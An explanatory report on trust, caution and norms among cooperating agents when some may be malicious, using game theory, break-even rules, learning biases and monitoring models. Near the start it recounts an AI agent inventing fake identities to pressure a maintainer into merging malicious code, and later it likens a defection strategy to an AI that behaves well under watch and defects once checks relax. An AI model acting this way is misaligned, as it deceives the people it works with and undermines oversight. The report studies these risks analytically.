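# Trust, Caution and Norms in Multi-Agent Cooperation When Some Agents May Be Malicious

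## What trust, caution and norms are, and how they pull against each other

Agents, whether people, firms or computer programs, can usually achieve more by relying on one another than by working alone, but this reliance also lets a hostile agent harm them. Game theorists, social scientists and computer scientists have studied how agents can keep the benefits of cooperation when some possible partners are malicious. Broadly, an agent can trust its partners, it can be cautious with them, or the group can set rules that apply regardless of who the partner is.

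Suppose a program that maintains a piece of software is offered a repair by another program it has never dealt with. Most such offers are honest and save the maintainer a day's work, but a few would put an attacker's code into the product. The maintainer can accept the repair as it is. It can also refuse it, read every line first, or run the code in an isolated environment, but these precautions lose time or useful help when the stranger is honest. Or the project can have a rule that no code goes in without review, and exclude anyone who tries to get around it.

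In July 2026, the human maintainer of an open-source project received a hostile version of this offer. The *Incident Report*, published that August by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how an AI agent under test invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### The terms

Trust is the willingness to rely on another agent without full checks or guarantees, and so to risk being harmed by it. Computer scientists often define it as a belief instead. *Trust in multi-agent systems*, a survey by Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), describes trust as an agent's belief that the other party will do what it says, or will return a favour, even though it could get a higher payoff by defecting (breaking off cooperation to its own advantage). Belief and willingness do not always match. The maintaining program may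 believe the stranger is probably honest and still decline, because one bad repair would be ruinous. If it has no other way to fix the fault in time, it may rely on a stranger it half doubts. The decision to rely exposes the program to harm, so the definition by willingness is more useful for weighing gains against risks.

Caution is any step that limits exposure to a possibly malicious agent, such as refusing, checking, filtering, or lowering the stakes. It becomes excessive distrust when it goes beyond the level that gives the best expected result for the actual proportion of malicious agents. When the only choice is to cooperate or refuse, refusing is excessive if the chance that a partner is honest exceeds the break-even probability, the point above which cooperating has the better expected result.

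A norm is a shared rule about what agents ought to do, usually backed by enforcement, and a sanction is a penalty for breaking one. *Trust and Norms for Interaction* (Luck, Munroe and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways of putting norms into a system of software agents. In the first, usually called regimentation, designers build the norms in as constraints that no agent can break. The system then behaves as planned, but somebody has to take it offline and alter it whenever the agents or their surroundings change, and individual agents lose opportunities that the rules did not foresee. In the second, each agent decides for itself whether to comply. This keeps the system flexible but makes it unpredictable, and enforcement is used to make compliance the more attractive choice. In the paper's example, an agent that would rather spend its tax money on a holiday abroad has to weigh the holiday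 against how the penalty for not paying would affect its other plans.

### Malicious and opportunistic agents

The tax example works because the agent has plans that a penalty can spoil. The same is true of an opportunistic agent, which betrays others only when it gains by doing so. A malicious agent wants the others to fail or be harmed, and may accept harm to itself to achieve this. The two can behave identically. For example, both might submit the same poisoned code, the opportunistic agent to steal a password it can sell and the malicious one to make the project collapse.

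The difference matters for deterrence. Suppose a betrayal earns the betrayer 10, the sanction takes away 50, and monitoring (spending resources to learn what another agent has done) catches three betrayals in ten. The expected sanction is 15, which is more than the gain, so an opportunist stays honest. But if the betrayer also gets 20 in satisfaction from the victim's loss, the gain rises to 30 and the agent betrays anyway. A heavier sanction might deter this agent, but only if the agent has something the sanction can take away. Luck and colleagues give the general condition that a punishment affects an agent's decision only if it hinders one of that agent's own goals. In their example from fashion, the penalty for dressing badly is a loss of social acceptance, and people who have no interest in acceptance dress as they like.

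An opportunist can also arrange to have nothing to lose. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller in an open system, which agents can enter and leave at will. The seller delivers shoddy goods, leaves once the buyer has paid, and returns under a new identity. A reputation record, which stores an agent's past conduct for other agents to consult, does little to deter such a seller. The agent in the AISI case was nearer to opportunism than to malice, because it acted to complete its assigned task and nobody had told it to deceive. Yet it would have lost little if any one of its invented identities had been banned, and it was the maintainer's caution that protected the project.

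Engineers of distributed computer systems often ignore motive. They call a participant that may behave in any way a Byzantine agent, and they design for the worst it could do.

### Two games

Much of the theory rests on two small games. The first, the Prisoner's Dilemma, dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher got two colleagues to play a game with its payoffs a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

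| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the four payoffs the temptation (here 3), the reward (2), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and Column reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. In a single round, then, trusting even an ordinary self-interested partner is a mistake. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe one solution in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The binding might come from a contract, a physical constraint,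 or a wider reputation that the player stands to lose.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Row hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nobody gains here by deserting a partner who hunts stag. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Which one the hunters reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to hunt it too. Dafoe and colleagues use harsher numbers, in which a pair of stag hunters gain 1 each, a hare is worth 0 and a hunter left alone with the stag loses 1.2. The likelihood then has to exceed about 55 per cent, so a hunter with no idea what the other will do is better off hunting hare,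 although both would prefer to share the stag. The harm from low trust is easiest to see in this game, because two honest and sensible hunters can miss the stag through doubt alone.

A sanction can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into the Stag Hunt. If a player who defects against a cooperator loses 2 points, the temptation payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the payoffs match those in the Stag Hunt table. Cooperating, which always scored less than defecting before, now scores more if the other player also cooperates, so each player still needs to trust the other. If every defector loses 2 points, even when both players defect, cooperating is better whatever the other player does (2 against 1, and 0 against minus 1), and neither needs to trust the other. Both results assume that every defection comes to light and that someone enforces the penalty.

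It also assumes that players care about their own score. Dafoe and colleagues hold that cooperation is impossible under pure conflicting interest, where one side's gain always comes with the other's loss. A partner whose only aim is to keep Row's payoff down puts Row in that position. It will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and leave Row to hunt the stag alone, and a fine on its own score will not deter it. Talking does not help Row much either. Between ordinary hunters, Dafoe and colleagues explain, announcing "stag" is enough, because a listener who believes it will hunt stag, and the speaker then does best by keeping its word. A malicious hunter would make the same announcement, and Row does not know which kind of hunter it is playing with.

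### Eight kinds of society

Luck and colleagues extend the problem from pairs of agents to whole societies. They describe a society by how strict its norms and enforcement are, how common malicious motives are among its members, and how much its members trust one another. Combining the high and low ends of these three scales gives eight types, which they label A to H.

| Society | Norms | Malicious motives | Trust | Result |
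|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lax | rare | low | misses cooperation with benign agents |
| B | lax | rare | high | most efficient |
| C | lax | common | low | rightly wary |
| D | lax | common | high | trusts where it should not |
| E | strict | rare | low | misses cooperation and is over-regulated |
| F | strict | rare | high | over-regulated |
| G and H | strict | common | high in one, low in the other | rules do the work of trust |

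Society D is the dangerous one because its members rely on each other although partners are likely to defect and the rules offer little protection. Luck and colleagues advise them to show as little trust as possible, which moves the society towards C. Members of A are as wary as those of C, but their partners mean them no harm, so they miss out on cooperation that would have gone well. Members of E miss out in the same way. In both E and F, strict enforcement hinders agents who were unlikely to misbehave anyway. Luck and colleagues judge B the most efficient because its members are free to deal with each other as they like and nobody spends effort on controlling them.

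In G and H, heavy regulation makes the level of trust between members less important, and Luck and colleagues do not say which of the two has more trust. Members still have to rely on whoever makes and enforces the rules, and Luck and colleagues mention trust in the society itself as a further dimension that their diagram leaves out. Ramchurn and colleagues make a similar distinction between individual-level trust, which is a belief about a particular partner, and system-level trust, which comes from rules of interaction that force participants to be trustworthy. Such rules may protect against one abuse and leave another open. In an open auction, everybody hears the bids, so the auctioneer cannot tamper with them, but the auctioneer still cannot count on bidders to reveal what the goods are worth to them.

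Luck and colleagues use "malicious motives" to mean a readiness to defect when there is more to gain elsewhere, which this report calls opportunism. Sanctions may well be enough to make G and H safe when agents are opportunistic. They may fail against agents that want to do harm, in which case safety would have to come from regimentation. Luck and colleagues compare G and H to electronic institutions, systems whose designers prescribe every action in advance and ensure compliance. Such a system would hold back saboteurs as well as opportunists, as long as its designers had anticipated what the saboteurs might try.

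The scheme is not based on measurements. Luck and colleagues assign no payoffs to the eight societies and do not quantify the burden of enforcement, and they leave it to later experiments to find out whether clear guidelines exist for a wider range of cases. They rank B above the rest by reasoning from the definitions, on the grounds that control takes effort and achieves little where hardly anyone defects. This reasoning does not establish how rare malice has to be before that holds, or whether low trust harms a society more than heavy rules do. The prevalence of malice also does not determine how much damage one malicious agent can cause. The program with the unknown helper falls somewhere between the scheme's extremes, among strangers who are mostly honest, but a single bad repair could outweigh many good ones.

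More seriously, the advice works only for someone who already knows how common malice is. Societies B and D have the same lax rules and high trust, so a member could not tell them apart until partners began to defect. Withdrawing trust is the right move in D, where it leads to C, but if members of B withdraw trust because they wrongly suspect their neighbours, they end up in A.

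## What excessive distrust costs, and why it persists

An agent that cannot tell what kind of society it has joined must estimate how many partners are honest and decide whether that is enough, given the stakes, to risk dealing with one. It can be wrong to deal or wrong to refuse, but it is much less likely to discover the mistake if it refuses.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that cooperating with an honest partner brings a gain G, cooperating with a malicious one brings a loss L, and refusing brings nothing. If p is the probability that the partner is honest, cooperating is worth, on average,

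pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when pG is greater than L − pL, which is the same as p(G + L) being greater than L. The agent should therefore cooperate when

p > L / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. For trust to be worthwhile on average, the ratio of honest to malicious partners must exceed L to G. In *Foundations of social theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman treats the decision to trust as this kind of calculation, based on the gain and loss the actor expects.

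Let G be 2 and L be 8. The break-even probability is then 0.8, so the agent should cooperate only if there are more than four honest partners for every malicious one. If 75 per cent are honest, the expected value of cooperating is 1.5 − 2, or −0.5, and the agent should refuse even though its partner is probably honest. An honest partner who is refused loses a deal.

The next table keeps the gain at 2 and changes only the loss.

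| Loss from a malicious partner | Break-even probability | Average result of cooperating when 95% are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.5 |
| 18 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 98 | 98% | −3.0 |
| 998 | 99.8% | −48.0 |

When 95 per cent of partners are honest, dealing with them is safe in the upper three rows of the table and dangerous in the lower two. The maintainer with the unknown helper is probably in the lower part. If an honest repair saves one day's work and a malicious one creates a hundred days' work, the maintainer should accept unchecked code only if more than 99 per cent of such offers are honest. Yamagishi and colleagues (2005) describe a theatregoer who could leave a coat on the seat to reserve it while going to the restroom. Taking the coat along may mean losing the seat, but that is better than losing the coat.

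An agent that refuses to cooperate often still gains something. If it gains R, it should cooperate when p is greater than (L + R)/(G + L). The 50 per cent threshold in the Stag Hunt follows from this formula, with G = 2, L = 0 and a hare worth R = 1. As the safe alternative improves, a stranger must be more likely to be honest for cooperation to be worth the risk.

Coleman's rule depends on the gain and loss that the agent expects, so a dishonest partner can manipulate those expectations instead of its own reputation. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing do this. Signing up friends and family has an obvious downside for the recruit, and the recruiters tell stories that present it as a benefit. If the recruit accepts the story, joining becomes the rational choice under Coleman's rule, even though the recruit's opinion of the recruiter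 has not changed.

People may also count the betrayal itself as part of the loss. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe an experiment in which Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants what chance of success they would need before taking a risk. Participants wanted at least a 37 per cent chance of winning a lottery, but a 54 per cent chance that a partner in a game was trustworthy. Under the break-even rule, these thresholds mean that the loss weighed about 0.6 times as much as the gain in the lottery and about 1.2 times as much in the game, so being cheated by a person counted about twice as heavily as the same loss by bad luck. Hong and Bohnet later replicated the result only partly, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the distress of betrayal is real, people who act on it are not making a mistake, because it is part of the harm. A software agent that copied the human threshold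 but felt no distress would refuse too often.

The calculation also assumes that the agent survives long enough for its gains and losses to average out. If one betrayal would put it out of business, L has to include everything it would have earned afterwards.

### Two kinds of error

An agent can err by trusting too little or too much. Suppose it gains G = 2 from cooperating with an honest partner and loses L = 8 from cooperating with a malicious one. If it believes that 70 per cent of partners are honest when the true figure is 95 per cent, it refuses to cooperate and forgoes an average of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.5 per encounter. If it believes that 90 per cent are honest when the true figure is 60 per cent, it cooperates and loses an average of 2.0 per encounter.

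A wrong estimate of the share of honest partners does no harm as long as it falls on the same side of 0.8 as the true share. If three quarters of an agent's partners are honest and it believes only half are, it is far too pessimistic but still right to refuse, because the true share is below 0.8. Distrust is therefore excessive only when it makes an agent refuse cooperation it should accept, so an agent can be cynical about its partners without being excessively distrustful.

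In a single encounter, an agent that wrongly refuses to cooperate gives up at most 2, the whole gain from a partner certain to be honest, while one that wrongly trusts can lose up to 8. The break-even rule already allows for the larger loss, which is why the threshold is 0.8 and not 0.5. An agent that also lowers its estimate to be safe counts the loss twice. If it marks a true 95 per cent down to 75 per cent, it refuses to cooperate and gives up 1.5 per encounter on average, for no benefit. Being unsure of the estimate does not justify the markdown either, at least for a single encounter, because the average result depends only on the agent's best estimate of p. Some psychologists think that evolution has built a lean towards caution into people. Psychologie Aktuell's report *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes this idea, known as error management theory, which holds that people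 may underestimate how trustworthy others are to avoid damaging mistakes.

Strong suspicion may not even provide much protection. BBC's *The surprising downsides of being a cynic* reports research in which extremely cynical people were little better protected than others from lies and scams, while their cynicism held back their social lives. The threshold rule assumes that an agent who refuses to cooperate avoids the loss. If a cynic still falls for some frauds, perhaps because suspecting everyone does not help to identify the fraud, it gives up the gains from cooperating without avoiding all of the losses.

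In negotiations, excessive distrust causes deals to fail. A review summarised by the British Psychological Society covers a range of studies in which participants turned down offers that were in their own interest because they suspected the other side's motives. Negotiating groups also judged the other group by its least trustworthy member, which is a poor way to estimate p. If one member of a delegation of ten is doubtful, p is near 90 per cent, but this method bases the estimate on that member alone. It might be reasonable if that member could wreck the agreement alone.

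An experiment with language models shows the harm caution does when waiting is also dangerous. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) built a game in which four agents each hold one part of a password. In every round an agent can pass, pay a coin to check a teammate's part, or submit the whole password. A correct password frees every agent still alive, a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it, and if nobody submits, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents start with four coins and keep what they have left if they escape. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a set schedule.

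When the scripted teammate was always right, agents running on GPT-5.1 made 0.4 checks per game and kept 3.80 coins each, while agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.7 checks and kept 0.86. The four other models fell in between, and the more a model's agents checked, the fewer coins they kept. Even when the teammate sometimes failed, which gave caution some value, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. Its agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Of the Gemini agents' deaths, 99 per cent came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password.

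Multiplying each death rate by the share of deaths from each cause gives a rough split between the two errors. GPT-5.1's agents died from a wrong password about 5 per cent of the time and from indecision about 11 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were about 0.5 per cent and almost 56 per cent. The heavy checking nearly eliminated deaths from misplaced trust, but it led to many times more deaths from indecision.

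Chen's payoffs penalize delay heavily, and the failing teammate was mistaken rather than hostile, so the relative harm of trusting too much and trusting too little would differ in other settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the two smaller models and may have hesitated for reasons other than distrust. GPT-5.4-mini, the other smaller model, hardly reduced its checking with a reliable partner, but it kept 3.44 coins because it checked little to begin with. In the calm version of the game, how much an agent checked mattered more than whether it had learned to trust.

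### Why mistaken refusals go uncorrected

An agent that trusts too much learns of its mistake when the goods do not arrive or the code fails, and it lowers its estimate of the partner. An agent that refuses too much gets no such evidence, because a partner it has turned away has no chance to show what it would have done. Over time, this difference in feedback matters more than the sizes of the two losses.

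Suppose a simple learner starts with a Beta(5,1) belief about its partners' honesty. It behaves as if it had already met five honest partners and one malicious one, so it puts the chance that a partner is honest at 5/6, or 83 per cent. Each honest partner adds one to the first number, and each betrayal adds one to the second. With G = 2 and L = 8, the learner cooperates while its estimate is above 80 per cent. In fact, 95 per cent of partners are honest. The table shows the effect of its first betrayal.

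| First betrayal comes at encounter | Estimate afterwards | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/7 = 71% | refuses |
| 2 | 6/8 = 75% | refuses |
| 3 | 7/9 = 78% | refuses |
| 4 | 8/10 = 80%, not above the threshold | refuses |
| 5 | 9/11 = 82% | carries on |

Once the learner refuses to cooperate, it gets no new evidence, so its estimate never changes. The chance that the first four partners are all honest is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81 per cent. In the other 19 per cent of cases, one betrayal ends cooperation permanently, even though cooperating in this population is worth 1.5 each time. A few more learners stop cooperating later, after a cluster of betrayals, which brings the total to about 21 per cent.

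When only 60 per cent of partners are honest, the same learner begins by trusting when it should not. It stops within four encounters 87 per cent of the time, and after about three on average. It loses 2.0 per encounter, or about 6 in total. A learner that wrongly gives up on the honest population loses as much after four refusals, and its losses continue to grow after that.

This learner considers only the next encounter and puts no value on what it would learn from an encounter. Its arithmetic is correct, and it treats good and bad news the same way. A population of such learners would contain many that were too suspicious, even though none of them was biased in how it thinks.

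Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether missing evidence has this effect on people in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. One group learned what a stranger had done only if they had chosen to trust that stranger, as in ordinary life. A second group always learned what the stranger had done, and a third received no feedback. Participants as a whole underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, and paying them for accurate estimates made no difference. The group that always received feedback was less cynical than the other two.

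PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes an experiment with 120 participants and 56 videos of strangers. Each participant had €7.50 and could keep it or hand it over to a stranger. If they handed it over, the pot could grow to €30, and the stranger decided whether to return half. Participants thought 52 per cent of the strangers would share, but 80 per cent did. With full feedback, the estimate rose to 71 per cent, and participants handed over the money 70 per cent of the time.

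A participant who trusted could gain or lose €7.50, so under the break-even rule trusting was worthwhile if the chance of a return was above 50 per cent. At the average estimate of 52 per cent, it looked barely worthwhile, and anyone slightly more pessimistic would have kept the money. At the true rate, trusting returned €12 on average, so each refusal cost an average of €4.50. The possible loss did not justify extra caution either, because it was no bigger than the possible gain.

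Participants already had low estimates of strangers' trustworthiness before the experiment, so it cannot show how those estimates formed. It does show that they persist under ordinary, selective feedback and move a good part of the way towards the truth under full feedback. The strangers were playing for small sums, and those who kept the money were opportunists at worst. Among saboteurs, the true rate of trustworthiness would be lower and the losses larger, and the participants' suspicion would perhaps be about right.

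### The hot stove effect

Selective feedback distorts beliefs about anything a learner can choose to avoid, including partners. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones. They proposed that the habit of repeating whatever has worked could explain why people and organisations often appear to dislike risk and resist change, which is usually attributed to their character.

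Jerker Denrell later showed, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), that a learner can underestimate a source without avoiding it altogether. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a source whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two is above zero, it draws ten more; otherwise it draws only one more. It then estimates the source's value by averaging all the payoffs it has seen. Across learners, the mean estimate is minus 0.141, and 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative estimate.

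This happens because the learner samples much more after a good first impression than after a bad one. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten further draws with an expected value of zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner makes only one further draw, which brings the expected average up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but the error left by a bad start is four times as large. Noisier payoffs increase the bias, and with a standard deviation of 5 the average belief falls to −0.705. Denrell proves that the bias arises for any distribution of payoffs, as long as the learner samples more when its first impression is better.

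An agent can therefore misjudge a whole class of strangers just by dealing with them less often after a poor start, even if it never shuts them out completely. Denrell's example is a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a bad experience with some of them, and then underrates the university's graduates in general. The bias shrinks with more observations, so the firm will eventually correct its view if it keeps hiring a few graduates, but an agent that refuses all dealings will not.

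Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, which give little weight to small samples, avoid this bias when their beliefs are averaged, but most of them still end up too low. In his simulations with a neutral starting belief, 53 per cent finished below zero when payoffs were fairly steady and 58 per cent when they were noisy. The pessimists outnumber the optimists but are only mildly wrong, and their views are weaker and rest on less evidence. So if most agents in a community think poorly of outsiders, an observer cannot conclude from this alone that the agents reason badly or that the outsiders deserve it.

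Pooling experience does not necessarily solve the problem. Denrell describes research by Le Mens and colleagues on online reviews, in which buyers avoid a product with poor reviews, and since reviewers are mostly buyers, few new reviews arrive to correct the old ones. Software agents are exposed to the same effect by design. Ramchurn and colleagues survey trust models that help an agent choose partners, and explain that an agent with a low score is not chosen when better-trusted partners are available. Unless the choosing agent is designed to try low-scoring partners again, it will keep its early mistakes about them.

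Distrust can also persist when evidence does arrive. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* (2025) describes an asymmetry principle, that bad news about someone weighs more than good news, and a tendency to give more weight to news that fits an existing belief. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 32 experiments that varied what participants knew or believed about a partner's character. When participants began with a bad opinion of the partner, how often the partner repaid their trust had a weaker effect on what they learned.

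How much this matters is less clear. *A Negative Reputation Reduces Trust Despite Trustworthy Behavior* (2025) found that a bad reputation can reduce trust in partners even when they behave well. But participants adjusted quickly to how their partners actually behaved, and reputation had only a small overall effect on their willingness to trust. This suggests that people mostly get over a bad first opinion if they can keep observing a partner, so a lack of observations seems to be a more serious obstacle to trust than a bad reputation.

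Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2009) reports an experiment in which people behaved less trustworthily when they could see that little was expected of them. The proposed explanation is that people feel less guilty about keeping the money when they know the other side expects nothing. In terms of the break-even rule, visible suspicion lowers p. Suppose 95 per cent of partners would honour a trusting approach but only 75 per cent would honour a grudging one. An agent that approaches everybody grudgingly will collect accurate evidence that it is right to refuse, but this feedback is misleading because it doesn't show how partners would respond to a trusting approach. The effect depends on partners caring what others expect of them, so it should be weak or absent with malicious agents.

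### The price of staying with known partners

An agent that doubts strangers can stay with partners it already knows instead of working alone. This feels less like refusal but has some of the same disadvantages. In 1994, the psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi built a theory around this that separates trust from assurance. Assurance is the expectation that a partner will behave well because its incentives leave it little choice, for example because cheating would end a valuable long-term relationship. Trust, in their sense, rests on a belief in the partner's good character or intentions, and it is needed where such incentives are missing. General trust is this kind of trust in people at large, including strangers.

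A committed relationship provides assurance, but the partners forgo better deals with outsiders. Suppose a known partner reliably provides a gain of 1 (R = 1), while strangers still offer a gain of 2 with a possible loss of 8. The break-even probability for trying a stranger then rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If 85 per cent of strangers are honest, dealing with one is worth 0.5 on average, and the agent should stay with its partner. If 95 per cent are honest, a stranger is worth 1.5, and a loyal agent gives up 0.5 each time. This loss is smaller than the 1.5 that an outright refuser gives up, and probably harder to notice, since the loyal agent still gains something every time.

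The distinction between trust and assurance helps explain a puzzle about national differences. Yamagishi notes in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* that many people believe Japanese society, and Japanese business in particular, has a high level of trust, while observers from Tocqueville to Fukuyama have described American society as the one with high general trust. Both views can be right if much of what people admire in Japanese business is assurance. Firms that deal with each other for decades may have little reason to doubt each other and little practice in judging outsiders.

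Experiments support the theory's claims about who commits. In *Trust and commitment formation* (1995), Yamagishi, Yamagishi and colleagues simulated a market of buyers and sellers. Greater social uncertainty, meaning a greater risk from dealing with an unknown partner, led more buyers to stay with a particular seller. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe tested the theory in both countries in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*. Uncertainty again promoted commitment, and under uncertainty people with high general trust committed less often than people with low general trust.

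Relying on known partners when strangers are risky is sensible, and the break-even rule recommends it. But people with low general trust do this most, so they meet the fewest strangers, even though they have the most to learn from meeting them if their low opinion is mistaken. Their satisfaction with the partners they keep is not evidence about the ones they passed over, since they could have good relationships with known partners whether or not their suspicion of outsiders was justified.

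### Small trials and their limit

If distrust persists for lack of evidence, an agent can gather some by offering a stranger a small job first and raising the stakes if it goes well. Shrinking the gain and the loss in the same proportion does not change the break-even probability, which is still 0.8 for a small job with a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.8. An agent that refuses the full-sized deal would therefore refuse the small one too if it considered only the next encounter. The reason to offer the small job is the evidence it gives about the stranger.

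After being betrayed by its first partner, the learner estimates a 71 per cent chance that the next will be honest. Four honest partners in a row would raise this to 82 per cent, back above the threshold. The learner expects to lose 0.86 on each full-sized encounter, but only 0.086 on one a tenth of the size, or about 0.34 over four trials. It also expects a one in three chance that all four partners will be honest, after which it would expect to gain 0.18 from each full-sized encounter. Even on its own pessimistic estimate, the trials are worthwhile if it expects at least six more encounters afterwards. In reality, with 95 per cent of partners honest, it gains slightly from the trials on average, and all four succeed 81 per cent of the time.

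The agent should decide on the number of trials beforehand and carry them all out. Denrell notes that his Bayesian learners' beliefs would not be skewed if they fixed the number of samples at the outset. An agent that stops after one bad trial but continues after a good one reproduces the hot stove effect on a smaller scale. The bias reverses if a learner takes more samples after a poor first impression, and it will on average come to think too well of what it is sampling.

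Where strangers come and go quickly, there may be no time for a series of trials. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011) warn in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that a society of software agents may break down when trust is too low for interactions to start. In their model, an agent deciding whether to delegate a task can make up for low trust with controls such as explicit incentives, monitoring or reputation. In a simulated environment where agents often arrived and left, this helped agents delegate when they had little trust to go on. An incentive to behave well raises p, and monitoring that catches sabotage early lowers L, so a first encounter that was not worth the risk can become acceptable.

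Small trials work against partners who cheat even when the stakes are small, but not against a patient malicious agent, which can do four honest jobs, worth 0.2 each to the learner, in order to inflict a loss of 8 on the fifth. If 60 per cent of agents are honest and 40 per cent are patient saboteurs, every trial succeeds, the learner's estimate climbs past 80 per cent, and it returns to full-sized deals that lose 2.0 each on average. A successful trial is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest partner would have behaved differently, and the smaller the trial, the less a dishonest partner gives up by behaving well. Larger trials give a dishonest partner more reason to cheat, which makes them both more informative and more dangerous.

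Limiting the loss in every encounter, not just the early ones, also protects against patient agents. Suppose the maintainer can run a stranger's program in an isolated environment, which reduces the damage from sabotage from 8 to 1, while the inconvenience reduces the gain from 2 to 1.5. The break-even probability of honesty falls to 0.4. If 95 per cent of strangers are honest, isolation yields 1.375 per encounter, compared with 1.5 from full trust. If 60 per cent are honest, isolation yields 0.5, while full trust loses 2.0 and refusal yields nothing. Isolation is better than refusal in both populations, so an agent can choose it without knowing which one it faces, and it keeps learning about strangers. But this option exists only for work that can stay isolated. A repair must eventually go into the product, and the possible loss is then 8 again.

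## How often to check a partner in repeated dealings

A maintainer who has accepted ten good repairs from one contributor has more evidence about that contributor than about a stranger. The maintainer and contributor expect to keep working together, and the maintainer has to decide how closely to read the eleventh repair.

### Trust as less checking

Some researchers define an agent's trust in a partner as the extent to which it has stopped checking what the partner does. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases its model on this definition because earlier work in game theory often measured trust by how much agents cooperate. An agent can cooperate without trusting anyone if it checks each of its partner's moves. An agent that never checks may not be trusting either, since one that always defects has no reason to check. Perret and colleagues therefore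 count an agent as trusting only if it checks its partner at first and then checks less once the partner has behaved well. An observer can measure this without knowing what goes on inside the agent, which is an advantage with language models.

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, reaches a similar account from a theory of how independent agents make and keep promises. A partner's record determines whether an agent deals with it at all, and any remaining doubt determines how often the agent samples the partner's work. In his equations, the rate of checking grows with the square root of the doubt, so four times as much doubt leads to twice as many checks. Burgess derives this by analogy with energy in physics and offers no measurements, so the exact relation is speculative. He also notes that agents differ in how much checking they can do. A battery-powered vehicle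 has to ration its checks, while a service in a data centre can watch its neighbours almost without limit.

### Three strategies

In the basic version of the model, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. The game ends at random, after 50 rounds on average, so neither agent knows which round will be the last.

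Most models of repeated games assume that each player automatically sees the other's move. Here an agent has to give up some payoff, the monitoring cost ε, to learn whether its partner cooperated. A buyer, for example, may need to spend time checking whether the goods that arrived are genuine.

Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. This requires checking the partner's move every round, which lowers Tit-for-Tat's payoff by ε each time.

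Trust-based cooperation starts as Tit-for-Tat and counts the partner's cooperative moves minus the partner's defections. When the count reaches a threshold, θ, it begins to cooperate by default and checks the partner's move in each round only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the game.

Trust-based defection is designed to exploit this by cooperating until the count reaches θ and then defecting in every round. Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues other goals once they relax their oversight.

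Two simpler strategies complete the set. One always cooperates, the other always defects, and neither pays for any checks.

### What it costs to look less often

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, worked out what a truster and an exploiter earn from each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Perret and colleagues later extended the analysis to other games. The formulas are easier to read in terms of E, the average number of rounds in which the exploiter betrays the truster before a check reveals it. If the game has r rounds,

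E = (1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) / p

With mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0, the totals over the whole game are

truster: θ(1 − ε) + S × E − ε(r − θ − E)

exploiter: θ(1 − ε) + T × E

Here S is the payoff from being exploited (−1) and T is the payoff from exploiting (2). During the first θ rounds, both agents cooperate, and checks reduce their payoffs. The truster then loses 1 in each of E rounds. After discovering the betrayal, it plays Tit-for-Tat against a partner that always defects, so it gains nothing and still loses ε in every remaining round.

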